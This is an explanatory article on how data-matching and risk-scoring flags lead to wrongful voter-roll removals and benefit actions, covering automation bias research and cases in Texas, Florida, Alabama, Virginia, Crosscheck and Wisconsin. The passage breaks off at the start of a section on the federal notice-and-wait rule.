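# Over-reliance on algorithmic flags in voter-roll and benefits administration

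## How a flag reaches an official, and how its errors are counted

Governments keep lists of people who are entitled to vote or to receive a benefit. Some entries are wrong because people die, move, start a job or misstate their income, and no office has enough staff to check millions of records by hand. Officials therefore use computers to compare or score records and to mark, or flag, the ones that look doubtful. A flag means that the person may be ineligible, overpaid or fraudulent. The result may be a letter, removal from the voter roll, a stopped payment or a debt, depending on an official or on a rule used in place of one.

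A wrong flag, or false positive, is one that falls on a person who is eligible or honest. Any checking system of this size will produce some, so a wrong flag is not in itself a scandal. The harm comes when an office treats a flag as proof, and how much harm it does depends on whether anyone checks the case before acting.

### From record to removal

Texas is a convenient example because its election law sets out most of the steps a flag goes through. The process starts with a second set of records to compare with the voter roll. Under the chapter of the Texas Election Code titled *Cancellation of Registration*, local registrars of deaths prepare an abstract of each adult resident's death certificate every month and send it to the county's voter registrar within seven days. For citizenship flags, the code's *Cancellation Because of Citizenship Status* covers people whom a court excused from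 jury service as non-citizens, and people who indicated that they were not citizens in connection with a motor vehicle or public safety record.

Somebody then has to set the threshold, which is how closely two entries must agree to count as the same person. A loose threshold might require only the same name and date of birth, which two different people will sometimes share. Also requiring the same identification number makes the threshold stricter, but it misses people whose number a clerk mistyped.

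The resulting list goes to the office that can act on it. In Texas, the matches go "for investigation" to the registrar of the county where the voter is registered, according to the state election advisory *Citizenship Requirements for Texas Elections* (2024). Any check by an official would happen at this stage. The Texas Election Code's *Cancellation Following Investigation by Registrar* permits, but does not require, a registrar to use "any lawful means" to look into a voter's eligibility, though not on grounds of residence alone. For people on the citizenship lists, the registrar's stated duty is to write to each of them and demand proof of citizenship. The registrar can check other records before sending the letter, but does not have to.

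Once the notice goes out, the voter has to do the checking. The advisory gives the voter thirty days from the date of the notice to respond with proof. If the voter doesn't, the registrar cancels the registration. A rule like this, which removes, suspends or charges a flagged person who does not answer in time, is called "action on silence". The appeal comes after the cancellation. Under the Texas Election Code's *Notice of Cancellation to Voter*, the registrar must send a second letter within thirty days of the cancellation, giving its date, the reason for it and a brief explanation of the right to challenge it. The registrar sends that letter to the mailing address on the voter's application and to any newer address the registrar knows of. A voter who missed the first letter because the address was out of date may well miss the second.

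The Texas Secretary of State's *2024 report on voter registration cancellations* lists 187 cancellations connected with citizenship. Registrars made 63 of them for non-citizenship and 124, about two thirds, because the voter had not answered the notice. Those who didn't answer could include non-citizens who saw no point in replying, as well as citizens who had moved or thought the letter was a scam, and the totals don't separate the two groups.

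A benefit flag reaches an official in much the same way as a voter-roll flag. Britain's Cabinet Office runs the National Fraud Initiative, which compares payroll, benefit and other records across public bodies every two years and sends each body a report of matches to investigate. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* describes the comparison as an automated process in which no decisions are made, and adds that "no assumption can be made" about fraud or error until a person has investigated. If the investigating office finds an overpayment, the claimant receives a notice of the debt with a deadline, and can usually appeal. A wrongly removed voter may not notice until election day, while a claimant whose payment stops will notice within the month and may have no money for rent during the appeal.

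### Matching and scoring

Most of the flagging described so far is data matching, which compares two sets of records and flags people whose entries agree or conflict. It can flag a voter who also appears in a death register, or a claimant whose declared income differs from an employer's report. Each flag rests on two particular records, and an official who has both can ask which one is wrong or whether they concern the same person. SAVE is a US federal system whose uses include benefits and voter list maintenance, according to a notice in the Federal Register. It also belongs in this category because it queries other databases, which may be out of date, as the American Immigration Council (2026) notes in *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)*.

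A risk score is a number from a statistical model that ranks people by how likely their case is to be wrong or fraudulent, as in the scoring of Dutch benefit claimants. The office picks a cut-off, often taking into account how many investigators it has, and flags everyone above it. A person can be flagged without any conflict between records, merely for resembling people whose cases looked bad in the past. The official therefore has much less to verify, and the person has very little to rebut.

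Many of the systems that flag voters and claimants simply match records and use no machine learning, although the word "algorithm" tends to make people think of statistical models. Their errors come mostly from outdated entries, mistaken identities and incorrect rules for interpreting records. A better statistical model would not fix these errors, and explaining the model would not help because these systems don't have one.

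### What the error rate hides

An agency can report how often a system is wrong as the fraction of eligible people it flags or as the wrong-flag share, which is the fraction of all flags that are wrong. These two figures can differ enormously for the same list. An official working from the list needs the wrong-flag share, but the agency can truthfully advertise the other figure.

An invented state has 5,000,000 registered voters, of whom 1,000 are ineligible. A match against another database flags 900 of the 1,000, and also wrongly flags 0.05% of the 4,999,000 eligible voters, or about 2,500 people. The list that reaches the counties therefore has about 3,400 names, and about 74% of them belong to eligible voters, even though the match correctly left 99.95% of eligible voters unflagged.

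The cause is the base rate, meaning how common the thing searched for is among everyone checked. Here it is 1 in 5,000. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the fraction of ineligible people whom the match finds, and *f* for the fraction of eligible people whom it flags. Then:

wrong-flag share = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*]

When *b* is tiny, even a very small *f* accounts for most of the sum. The example below keeps the match the same and changes only the number of ineligible voters.

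| Ineligible voters among 5,000,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Wrong-flag share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 2,500 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2,500 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,495 | 22% |

So a system's accuracy in one setting is a poor guide to the quality of its flags in another. If the same match were run on 100,000 benefit claimants, 5% of whom had been overpaid, it would produce 4,500 right flags and about 48 wrong ones, a wrong-flag share of 1%. Someone who had seen those results would have good reason to trust the match, but would be badly misled if they expected the same share on the voter list. For the wrong-flag share on that list to fall to 10%, the match could wrongly flag only about 100 eligible people, or one in 50,000.

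Suppose the registrars send a notice to everyone on the list and remove anyone who doesn't reply. If 40% of the wrongly flagged voters miss the notice, 1,000 eligible voters lose their registration. Even if all 900 ineligible voters are removed too, more than half of the people removed are eligible to vote.

Suppose instead that officials first look each person up in another source, such as a passport or naturalization record, and clear 80% of the wrong flags before posting anything. Confirming a flag with a source other than the one that produced it, before acting on it, is called independent verification. Five hundred wrong flags remain. If 40% of those voters miss the notice, the state removes 200 eligible people instead of 1,000, with the same match and the same deadline. The figure of 200 is a little optimistic because it assumes that people officials cannot clear are no more likely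 than the rest to miss a letter. Someone with thin or outdated records may well have an outdated address too. If 60% of them missed the notice, the state would remove 300 eligible people, still far fewer than 1,000.

Acting against people who don't reply also makes an office undercount its errors. In the version with no prior check, 1,500 of the 2,500 wrongly flagged voters answer the notice. If all of them prove their eligibility, the office learns of only those 1,500 errors and puts its wrong-flag share at 1,500 out of 3,400, or 44%, when the true figure is 74%. It records the other 1,000 people as correct removals. Error rates compiled from replies are therefore best read as minimums, unless someone has followed up the people who never replied.

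### Automation bias

In the example, a check by officials prevents most of the damage, assuming they really check. They may instead accept the flag without checking it, a problem known as automation bias. The concept came out of research on aircraft cockpits well before anyone applied it to welfare offices.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked whether computers that monitor an aircraft and recommend actions to pilots introduce new mistakes. They compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without such an aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on the same line of research, describes an experiment with this design. Eighty students steered a symbol on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid meant to prompt them when something needed a response. Over 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, missed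 6 events that needed a response, and gave 6 prompts that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

On average, students with the aid followed 3.92 of its 6 wrong prompts. Skitka calls these errors of commission, which means acting on the computer's prompt without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. The same students missed 2.44 of the 6 events the aid did not flag, while students without an aid, who had to keep looking, missed 0.18. Failing to look for a problem because the computer has not flagged one is an error of omission.

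When a flag is wrong, commission errors matter most. An official makes one by acting on the flag after discounting contrary evidence, or without opening the file that contains it. Omission errors occur in unflagged cases, when an investigator stops looking for overpayments or fraud that the system missed.

The students followed wrong prompts even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that its prompts were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aid still improved their performance, with students who had it averaging 88.67 correct responses across all 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. An office that threw out its flags because officials sometimes follow wrong ones might therefore make more mistakes overall, depending on how good the flags were.

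Divided attention is a large part of why people stop checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency, or reduced vigilance over an automated task, occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A caseworker with several hundred flags and a telephone that keeps ringing is in a similar position. But the students' joystick task differs considerably from work in a benefits office. The students had seconds to respond and nothing at stake, while a county clerk may have weeks and a statute to follow. Only about 6% of the aid's prompts were wrong, so following them was usually sensible. These experiments show that the tendency exists, but not how strong it is among officials.

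### Three things that "over-reliance" can mean

Automation bias describes how individuals behave, so it may not explain every case in which an agency acts on a wrong flag. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can hide different causes and so lead to ineffective remedies, often training. In voter-roll and benefits administration, the term is used for at least three different things.

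A caseworker may defer to a flag despite having the claimant's file and the time and authority to compare the two. This is automation bias in the strict sense. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a single decision will rarely prove it, since a person can also weigh the evidence honestly and get it wrong. They suggest that experts examine the conditions of review, such as time stamps. Forty confirmations in ten minutes would suggest that the caseworker had not weighed the evidence.

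Remedies aimed at the individual have had mixed results even in the laboratory. In a second experiment, Skitka tested several on 144 students. Adding a partner to help monitor the instruments did not change the number of wrong prompts they followed, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each prompt. Telling the students that they must verify did not reliably reduce the number either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand helped, lowering the average from 3.84 of 6 wrong prompts followed to 2.59, which is still more than two in five.

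An office may also order action before anyone checks the flags. Missouri directed its county officials to suspend the registrations of voters whom SAVE had flagged, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*. A clerk who carries out such an instruction may think the list is unreliable. Whoever wrote the directive deferred to the flags, and teaching the clerk about cognitive bias will not change that. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar gap in European law. The EU's AI Act requires the companies that supply high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias. But the agency using the system controls the workload, the training and the working environment, and the Act does not mention automation bias when it lists that agency's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty should extend to the agency as well.

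In some systems, no official checks the flag. A program compares the records, prints the notice, waits for the deadline and enters the debt, and no person sees the case unless the claimant complains. This isn't over-reliance in the psychological sense, because no one is making a decision. A rule that requires officials to act when someone doesn't reply can have the same result, even in a staffed office. If a voter doesn't reply and the registrar must cancel the registration on the thirty-first day, whatever other records might show, the registrar takes part in the process without exercising any judgment.

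## Citizenship and felon lists in Florida, Texas, Alabama and Virginia before 2025

On January 25, 2019, Texas Secretary of State David Whitley announced that about 95,000 registered voters matched people whom the state's driver's license agency had identified as non-citizens. About 58,000 of them had voted at least once. His office had already given the data to Attorney General Ken Paxton, who can prosecute illegal voting, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Secretary Whitley Issues Advisory On Voter Registration List Maintenance Activity* (2019). Paxton tweeted the figures under the words "VOTER FRAUD ALERT" when no county yet had any names to check, The Texas Tribune (2019) reported. The next day, President Trump claimed that 58,000 non-citizens had voted in Texas.

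### Why the Texas list caught citizens

The match was good at establishing identity because it required a combination of details that two people rarely share. The first and last names had to agree, along with a full Social Security number, a license number, or both the date of birth and the last four digits of the Social Security number.

But the match couldn't establish whether a person was still a non-citizen. The Department of Public Safety, which issues Texas licenses, had recorded that the person showed a green card, work visa or similar document when getting the license. A license lasts several years, and its holder doesn't have to tell the department if they become a citizen. Julieta Garibay renewed hers in 2017, took the oath of citizenship in April 2018, registered to vote two days later and voted that November. She was a legal voter, but her license record still listed her as a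 non-citizen.

Many people were in her position. The *Original Complaint* (2019) in a lawsuit by the League of United Latin American Citizens (LULAC), a civil rights group, cited an estimate that nearly 53,000 people became citizens in Texas in fiscal year 2014 alone. The state had reason to expect the problem, because officials in Whitley's office had told the Tribune a year earlier that similar checks elsewhere had run into trouble with naturalized citizens. Colorado had narrowed a list of 11,805 suspected non-citizens to about 141, whom local officials still had to verify.

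### What the counties did

The list also contained a plain mistake. On the Tuesday after the announcement, Whitley's staff began telephoning counties to withdraw names. They had included people who registered to vote at the license agency's own offices and had proved their citizenship there. This accounted for about 25,000 of the roughly 98,000 names the state eventually distributed. The Tribune's county figures show how unevenly the mistake fell:

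| County | Names on the original list | Names withdrawn after the state's calls |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | about 30,000 | about 18,000 |
| Dallas | 9,938 | more than 1,700 |
| Tarrant | about 5,800 | about 1,100 |
| Travis | 4,558 | 634 |
| McLennan | 366 | 366 |

Texas's correction to its list was also unreliable. The state told Cameron County that more than 1,500 of its roughly 1,600 names would come off the list. County staff could find only about 300 of these, and the state then called back to say its first figure was wrong.

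The list also wrongly flagged naturalized citizens like Garibay, whom the counties had to identify themselves. El Paso's elections administrator saw one of her own employees on the list, a woman for whom the office had held a naturalization party. Williamson County cut its list of 2,033 names in half by removing the state's mistakes and the naturalized citizens it could identify. No one established what share of the whole list was wrongly flagged, but the first mistake alone accounted for about a quarter of the names.

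Most large counties distrusted the list and waited. The Tribune asked 13 of the 15 largest, and only Galveston said it would send letters immediately. Galveston mailed 92 of the thirty-day notices on Monday and learned on Tuesday that 62 should not have been sent. Cheryl Johnson, who ran the county's voter roll, said the state had told her to use other resources to check people, and that she had none. Civil rights advocates quoted by the Tribune said four smaller counties also sent letters.

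The over-reliance was mainly in the Secretary of State's office, which published the total and gave the names to a prosecutor before anyone had looked into individual cases. Many local officials doubted the flags from the start, so this doesn't look much like automation bias among them.

### The court order and the settlement

On February 27, federal judge Fred Biery (2019) ordered counties not to remove anyone on the list from the voter rolls or send more letters without his approval. They could still look for non-citizens in their own records. He noted that officials had so far identified about 80 ineligible people among the 98,000. That was an early count from a review he was halting, so it doesn't show that everyone else on the list was eligible. He accepted that the state had acted in good faith, but called its letters to naturalized citizens "ham-handed and threatening". He had not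 yet ruled on the plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction, and the case settled two months later.

Seven counties cancelled 14 registrations because the voters had not answered the counties' letters, and some of these cancellations came after the judge's order. The counties reinstated all 14, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties removed 14 voters from the rolls in citizenship review* (2019). Nobody knew how many of the 14 voters were citizens. Counties would probably have cancelled far more registrations if the large ones had sent their letters on the first day.

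The *Settlement Agreement* (2019) allowed the state to flag only people who registered to vote and later showed the license agency non-citizen documents, such as a green card. That sequence is much harder to reconcile with being a citizen than the reverse. The state could no longer flag someone who got a license with a green card, then naturalized and registered to vote.

The state also agreed to send counties daily corrections when a flagged person proved their citizenship at a license office. A new notice would tell voters that they could reply by email, and that they could get their registration back immediately if they brought proof later, but the thirty-day deadline stayed. The state would pay $450,000 toward the plaintiffs' legal costs. The plaintiffs did not concede that the Texas cancellation law complied with federal law, and they kept the right to challenge it.

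The agreement greatly reduced the effect of list maintenance on naturalized citizens, though the Texas Secretary of State had said it would eliminate the effect entirely. When the state ran the revised match in 2021, it flagged 11,737 voters, about an eighth of the 2019 number. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that 109 of the 641 people on Bexar County's list, or 17%, had registered at their naturalization ceremonies, as had 60 of the 408 on Travis County's. The new rule should have excluded most of them, since people normally stop using a green card once they are citizens. Nina Perales, a lawyer in the 2019 litigation, called the flaw systematic, whatever its cause. Texas has since also run its roll through SAVE, the federal citizenship database, which flagged 2,724 voters in 2025, according to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune.

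### Florida in 2000 and 2012

Florida's felon list before the 2000 election failed for a different reason, loose matching. The state barred people with felony convictions from voting unless they had regained their rights, and hired a contractor, Database Technologies, to find them on the roll. It told the firm to accept partial matches, including surnames that agreed in only 80% of their letters. This flagged people whose names and other details merely resembled a felon's, so the wrong person could lose the vote even when the conviction record was accurate. County supervisors were supposed to check the names, and some refused to use the list. The US Commission on Civil Rights reported in 2001 that at least 14.1% of the people on Miami-Dade County's list were there in error, a figure that excludes anyone who was wrongly listed and never appealed.

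Florida's 2012 list had the same weakness as the later one in Texas. Secretary of State Ken Detzner compared the voter roll with motor vehicle records and flagged people who had once shown a green card or foreign passport. The first list had about 180,000 names. The state cut it to about 2,600, but it still included errors. Only about 85 people came off the rolls, according to the Tribune. Karla Arcia, originally from Nicaragua, and Melande Antoine, originally from Haiti, were among the citizens on the list, and both sued.

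### The 90-day rule

Their lawsuit concerned the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, a federal law that limits how and when states may remove voters. The act requires a state to finish any program "to systematically remove the names of ineligible voters" at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. Detzner had suspended the motor vehicle match in April 2012, but removals continued into May and June, within 90 days of the primary. He then planned to run a second search, using SAVE, within 90 days of the general election.

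In *Karla Vanessa Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State*, Judge Martin (2014) held for a 2–1 majority of the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court that the rule covered both searches. She considered a program systematic when officials compare whole databases and mail notices to the people who match, without investigating each person. The Act makes exceptions for people who ask to come off the roll, people who have died, and people whom state law disqualifies for a criminal conviction or mental incapacity, but not for non-citizens.

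She explained the rule as a balance of risks. For most of the election cycle, a wrongly removed voter has time to get back on the roll. Close to an election there may not be time, so the state has to stop mass removals, though it may still remove people it has investigated individually. The 90-day rule has a large exception for convictions, so it would not have stopped Florida's 2000 list, even though that list was also a mass computer match.

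Detzner argued that Congress was thinking of voters who lose their eligibility, whereas a non-citizen was never a valid registrant. Martin replied that this reading would make the words "any program" meaningless. She also pointed out that someone with a conviction may have been ineligible from the start, and the Act doesn't treat that person differently. Von Spakovsky (2024) takes a view similar to Detzner's in *The National Voter Registration Act Does Not Prevent States from Removing Aliens*, published by the Heritage Foundation, and says the deadline applies only to voters who have moved.

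Detzner had a better argument about the Act's general list of permitted removals, which doesn't mention non-citizens either. If the court read that list as strictly as it read the exceptions to the 90-day rule, a state might never be able to remove a non-citizen. Martin acknowledged that this would raise constitutional concerns and left the question for another case. Still, Detzner and von Spakovsky largely pass over the main practical difficulty, which is that a state running a mass match doesn't yet know which of the flagged people are non-citizens. The deadline exists to protect the citizens among them.

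The ruling came two years after the election it concerned. The plaintiffs had asked the court to hurry, but the court declined because Detzner had assured it that no citizen would be mistakenly removed before election day.

### Alabama and Virginia in 2024

Ten years later, Alabama tried a similar search in the same circuit. In August 2024, 84 days before the general election, Secretary of State Wes Allen announced that he was starting to remove 3,251 voters to whom the Department of Homeland Security had once issued non-citizen identification numbers. According to Michigan Public (2024), he acknowledged that some had since become citizens. His office made all 3,251 inactive anyway and gave the list to the state attorney general for possible prosecution.

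His chief of staff testified in October that about 2,000 of them were legally registered citizens. According to ABC News' *A federal judge halts an Alabama program that purged thousands of legal voters*, more than 900 had proved their eligibility themselves by September, and the office reactivated another 1,000 in October after checking license information held by a different state agency. The office had disqualified at least 159. So at least roughly 60% of the flags were wrong, and the office found half of the known errors through a check it could have tried before making anyone inactive.

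Judge Anna Manasco halted the program until after the election because it broke the 90-day rule. The state then had to write to tell the people it had wrongly made inactive that they could vote, ABC News reported in *Alabama secretary of state assures voters swept up in purge that they can vote*.

Two weeks after her ruling, a similar dispute in Virginia ended the other way. Virginia had cancelled about 1,600 registrations after the 90-day period began, mostly of people whose motor vehicle paperwork indicated that they were not citizens. A notice gave each of them 14 days to respond. The state argued that the removals were individual because it was acting on each person's own statements. A federal judge disagreed and ordered the voters restored, but the Supreme Court suspended that order on October 30, six days before the election, which left the removals in place. Three justices dissented.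 The majority gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether it rejected the reasoning in Arcia or had another reason, such as reluctance to change the rolls so late.

### The defense that a flag only starts an inquiry

State officials have usually answered criticism of these lists by saying that a flag proves nothing and only prompts a review. This defense has considerable merit. In its 2019 advisory, Texas told counties to treat every match as "weak", forbade them to cancel anyone on the match alone, and allowed them to close a case without contacting the voter. Texas gave similar warnings in 2021. The process worked for the flagged naturalized citizens whom Bexar and Travis counties cleared that year, and the Secretary of State's spokesman said this was how it was supposed to work.

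The defense is weaker for voters whom the county could not clear. *Election Advisory No. 2021-11* (Ingram, 2021) told registrars that being on the list was reason to believe a voter was ineligible, unless the county's own investigation showed that the voter was a citizen. Otherwise, the county had to send the usual thirty-day notice. The registrar then had to cancel the registration if the voter didn't answer or if the post office returned the letter with no forwarding address, even though a returned letter is evidence about the voter's address, not their citizenship.

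Texas counties often lacked the means to investigate. Bexar County could identify people who had registered at naturalization ceremonies because its staff had started labeling those forms years earlier, but most counties don't appear to track them. Counties also lost much of their freedom to leave doubtful cases alone. In 2021 the legislature allowed the Secretary of State to withhold money from counties that were slow to act on the lists. The state's elections director reminded them of this by email in November, and several counties then sent out notices.

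By mid-December, Texas counties had cancelled 2,327 registrations under the revised process. Registrars had verified that 278 of those people were not citizens. Nearly all the rest had not replied in time, so registrars had not established whether most of the people removed were citizens. In at least three Texas counties, US citizens have lost their registrations for not answering such letters, according to an investigation on which Churchill reported for ProPublica and the Tribune.

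A citizen who loses their registration this way can get it back at the polling place by showing proof, which protects someone who has a passport or naturalization certificate and thinks to bring it. Ivan Henson, an accountant born in New Mexico, received a notice in 2021 and quickly mailed copies of his birth certificate and passport. He told the Tribune he could do this because he was self-employed and had his own copier, and that he worried about people who didn't have the time.

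## Matching names and addresses: Interstate Crosscheck and Wisconsin's list of movers

Texas could usually tell that a license record and a voter registration belonged to the same person by comparing license and Social Security numbers. States looking for people who have moved away or registered twice often have less information to compare. No common number links registrations across state lines, so a match between two states may rest on a first name, a last name and a date of birth. On a large enough list, some different people will share all three.

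### Why strangers share a name and a birth date

Suppose 3,000 voters have the same first and last name, and their birth dates are spread evenly over fifty years, or 18,250 possible dates. Any two of them have only a 1 in 18,250 chance of sharing a birth date. But a matching program compares everyone with everyone else, and *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If *D* is the number of possible dates, then:

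expected coincidental pairs = [*n*(*n* − 1)/2] / *D*

The 3,000 people form 4,498,500 pairs. Dividing by 18,250 gives about 246 pairs who share a name and birth date by chance, even if none of them registered twice.

Pooling the rolls of several states makes the problem worse, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. A state with 1,500 voters of that name would expect about 62 coincidental matches. If it pools its roll with that of another state that also has 1,500, the expected total rises to 246, and about half of those pairs look like one person registered in both states.

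The real number is higher still, because birth dates aren't spread evenly. Names go in and out of fashion, so people who share one tend to be close in age. If the 3,000 voters were all born within twenty years, the formula would give 616 pairs instead of 246. Some names also depend on the date of birth. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, note that voters called June were likely to be born in June, and those called Josefina on March 19, Josefina's name day.

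Officials can rule out some coincidental matches with details they already have. The Brennan Center's *Investigator's Guide to "Voter Fraud"* describes 22 pairs of New Hampshire voters who were suspected of double voting because their first and last names matched, even though the middle names in each pair differed.

In a 2008 study, McDonald and Levitt found 884 pairs of New Jersey vote records from the 2004 election with the same name and birth date. They simulated how many pairs would arise by coincidence and estimated that 300 to 500 people had voted twice. By that estimate, about half the pairs were coincidences. They used the real age distribution of voters, but did not account for changes in which names were popular and assumed that birthdays were spread evenly across the year. Both simplifications make coincidences seem rarer than they are, which inflates the estimate of double voting.

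### How many people really vote twice

Goel and colleagues corrected for these patterns and applied the method nationwide. They started with a commercial file recording about 126 million votes cast in the 2012 presidential election. They excluded seven states with unreliable records, and everyone listed as born on the first of a month, since clerks sometimes enter that date when they don't know the real one.

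The remaining 104 million records contained 763,133 pairs with the same first name, last name and date of birth. For each combination of name and birth year, the researchers calculated how many pairs to expect by chance and subtracted that from the number they found. This left about 21,700 apparent double votes, which scaled up to about 33,000 in the full electorate, or one for every 4,000 voters. McDonald and Levitt's method would have given about 200,000 for the same 104 million records.

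Even one in 4,000 is probably too high, because a clerical error can look like a second vote. Charles Jeter, a state representative in North Carolina, appeared to have voted in both Carolinas in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book, the list of voters at a polling place, beside his old registration instead of her own. Goel and colleagues calculated that mistakes in 1.3% of voting records would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. They checked electronic records against poll books in 47 Philadelphia precincts and found that 1% of the people who had not signed a poll book were recorded as having voted. If the whole country had that error rate, the estimate would fall to about one double vote per 13,000 votes. One city's records can't establish the national rate, but they show that errors of this size occur.

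### What Crosscheck's flags were worth

Kansas ran Interstate Crosscheck, a program that compared the voter rolls of a group of states. It sent each state a list of that state's registrations that matched the first name, last name and birth date on a registration in another member state. In 2012 the program processed more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million.

Goel and colleagues asked every participating state for its list, and only Iowa could supply what they needed. Its 2012 list had 100,140 pairs. Iowa withheld the Social Security numbers, but indicated whether the last four digits agreed. Two different people who share a name and birth date have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of also sharing those digits, so agreement very nearly proves that they are one person. The states had both sets of digits for 34,900 of the pairs:

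| Registration used to vote in 2012 | Same digits (almost certainly one person) | Different digits (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the one with the earlier date | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the one with the later or an unknown date | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total | 25,987 | 8,913 |

Crosscheck did fairly well at finding people with two registrations. About 74% of these pairs were one person, so 26% were wrongly flagged. But it was almost useless for finding people who had voted twice. In 1,476 of the 1,483 pairs where both registrations had a vote, the votes came from two different people. Crosscheck blurred this distinction in 2013 when it circulated a figure of 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters", which was a count of registrations with matching names and birth dates.

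A registrar who is sure that two registrations belong to one person still has to decide which to cancel. Crosscheck's guide recommended canceling the one with the earlier date, provided the last four digits of the Social Security numbers agreed and the middle names were consistent. Indiana adopted much the same rule by law. People normally register again after they move, but the later date does not always belong to the current registration. Some states record the date when a person first registered, and others the date when the record last changed. Someone who leaves a state and later returns may also get their old registration back, with its old date.

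In the Iowa data, 2,542 people cast their only vote on the earlier registration, while 7 pairs showed a double vote. Canceling the earlier registration would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote it prevented. The exact ratio is unreliable because there were so few double votes. The 2014 list gives 2,018 against 9, or about 224 to 1. Goel and colleagues note that double voting may have been unusually rare in this group of states, though the legitimate votes at risk would still far outnumber the double votes prevented if the true number of double votes were five or ten times higher. Some people whose registrations were canceled would have managed to register again, so not all of these obstructed votes would have been lost.

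The ratio also assumes that the registrar has the Social Security digits. For 65% of Iowa's pairs, at least one state didn't have them. A registrar who relied on name and birth date alone would also cancel registrations in pairs made up of two different people. Among the pairs in the table, this would raise the number of obstructed votes from 2,542 to as many as 5,696, while preventing the same 7 double votes.

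Crosscheck ended because of security failures rather than its wrong flags. Kansas stopped using it in 2017 after a Homeland Security audit found vulnerabilities, according to Hegeman's *Interstate Crosscheck voter database program suspended in lawsuit settlement*. Florida officials had also released the partial Social Security numbers of 945 Kansas voters in response to an open records request, and those voters sued. In the December 2019 settlement, Kansas acknowledged the improper disclosure and agreed not to restart the program until it had better safeguards (ACLU of Kansas, 2019). By 2021, researchers were describing Crosscheck as defunct.

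### Wisconsin's accidental test

Many states instead joined the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a nonprofit governed by its member states. ERIC has better data than Crosscheck had, including motor vehicle records and the Postal Service's change-of-address file, and it looks for people who have moved as well as duplicates. Its membership agreement keeps the lists confidential, so outsiders normally can't measure how often they are wrong. Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) found a way to do so in Wisconsin in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*.

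In October 2017 ERIC gave Wisconsin the names of 341,855 registered voters who might have moved. The state election commission mailed each of them a postcard. Only 6,153 people replied that they were still at the same address, and the state removed the other 335,702 from the rolls. In the primary the following February, some of them went to vote and found they were no longer registered.

The commission reviewed the data and found that many flags had innocent explanations. Some people had registered a vehicle at a business, a vacation home or their child's college address. In other cases, the two records spelled a street name differently. The commission restored 12,133 registrations on its own initiative. For the April, August and November elections, it also gave polling places a separate poll book listing the remaining suspected movers. Anyone on that list who still lived at the old address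 could sign the book and vote.

ERIC's confidentiality rule did not cover these books, because Wisconsin law gives the public a right to see poll books. Huber and colleagues collected the books from a random sample of precincts and checked each of the 60,145 suspected movers against the state's voter files from before and after the 2018 elections. Voting requires a current address, so someone who voted at the flagged address evidently hadn't moved. The researchers estimated that about 9,000 people statewide had voted at their flagged address, or 3.5% of everyone in the books. Including people who voted from the same address under a new registration number raised the share to about 4%.

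That 4% is a minimum because an error showed up only if the person voted. Someone who didn't move and didn't vote can't be distinguished in the data from someone who moved away, and more than half of Wisconsin's registered voters have no recorded vote in those three elections under their existing registration number. The figure also leaves out the 12,133 people whose registrations the commission had restored before it printed the books. If all of them were wrongly flagged, adding them to the people who returned the postcard and the people who voted at the flagged address brings the total to about 28,000 known errors, or 8% of the original list. Among suspected movers who voted somewhere in Wisconsin, about 9% voted at the flagged address. Huber and colleagues think this is probably an overestimate for the people in the books, since a voter who hasn't moved is easier to trace than one who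 has.

So most of ERIC's flags were right, and the researchers say that states should keep using it. The postcard was the weak part of the process. Of the roughly 28,000 people the state or the researchers identified as still living at the flagged address, only 6,153 (22%) had returned it. The other 78% is a much larger share than the 40% of wrongly flagged voters who missed their notice in the invented example earlier. Some people mistake these cards for junk mail or a scam, and others say they never received one.

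Huber and colleagues suggest treating postcards that the post office returns as undeliverable differently from those that get no reply. A returned card is at least some evidence that a person has moved. About 84,000 cards came back and about 252,000 went unanswered.

### Who was wrongly flagged

The flags were wrong more often for minority registrants than for white ones. Using each person's predicted probability of belonging to a racial or ethnic minority, Huber and colleagues estimated that at least 6.5% of minority registrants in the movers books voted at the flagged address, compared with at least 2.7% of white registrants. Differences in turnout don't explain the gap, because it remains among people who voted. In that group, about 21% of Black suspected movers voted at the flagged address, compared with about 10% of white ones.

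The researchers had expected apartment buildings and large households to account for much of the gap, since their addresses and residents are easier to confuse, but adjusting for these barely changed it. They think the cause may be that minority voters move more often, which makes their latest address harder to identify, though they had no records of earlier moves to test this. Comparing people within the same municipality shrank the gap by about a third.

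A later Wisconsin list had a similar pattern. The Guardian's *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin to purge thousands of eligible voters* reports that people in non-white and low-income zip codes were more likely to be on the list, and more likely to be on it by mistake. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a rule that applies the same test to everyone will remove more eligible people from a group whose records are less reliable.

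### The federal notice-and-wait rule

Wisconsin could remove people immediately because it has long allowed voters to register on election day, which exempts it from the National Voter Registration Act. The Act, which also contains the 90-day rule, requires most states to follow a much slower procedure for people who seem to have moved.

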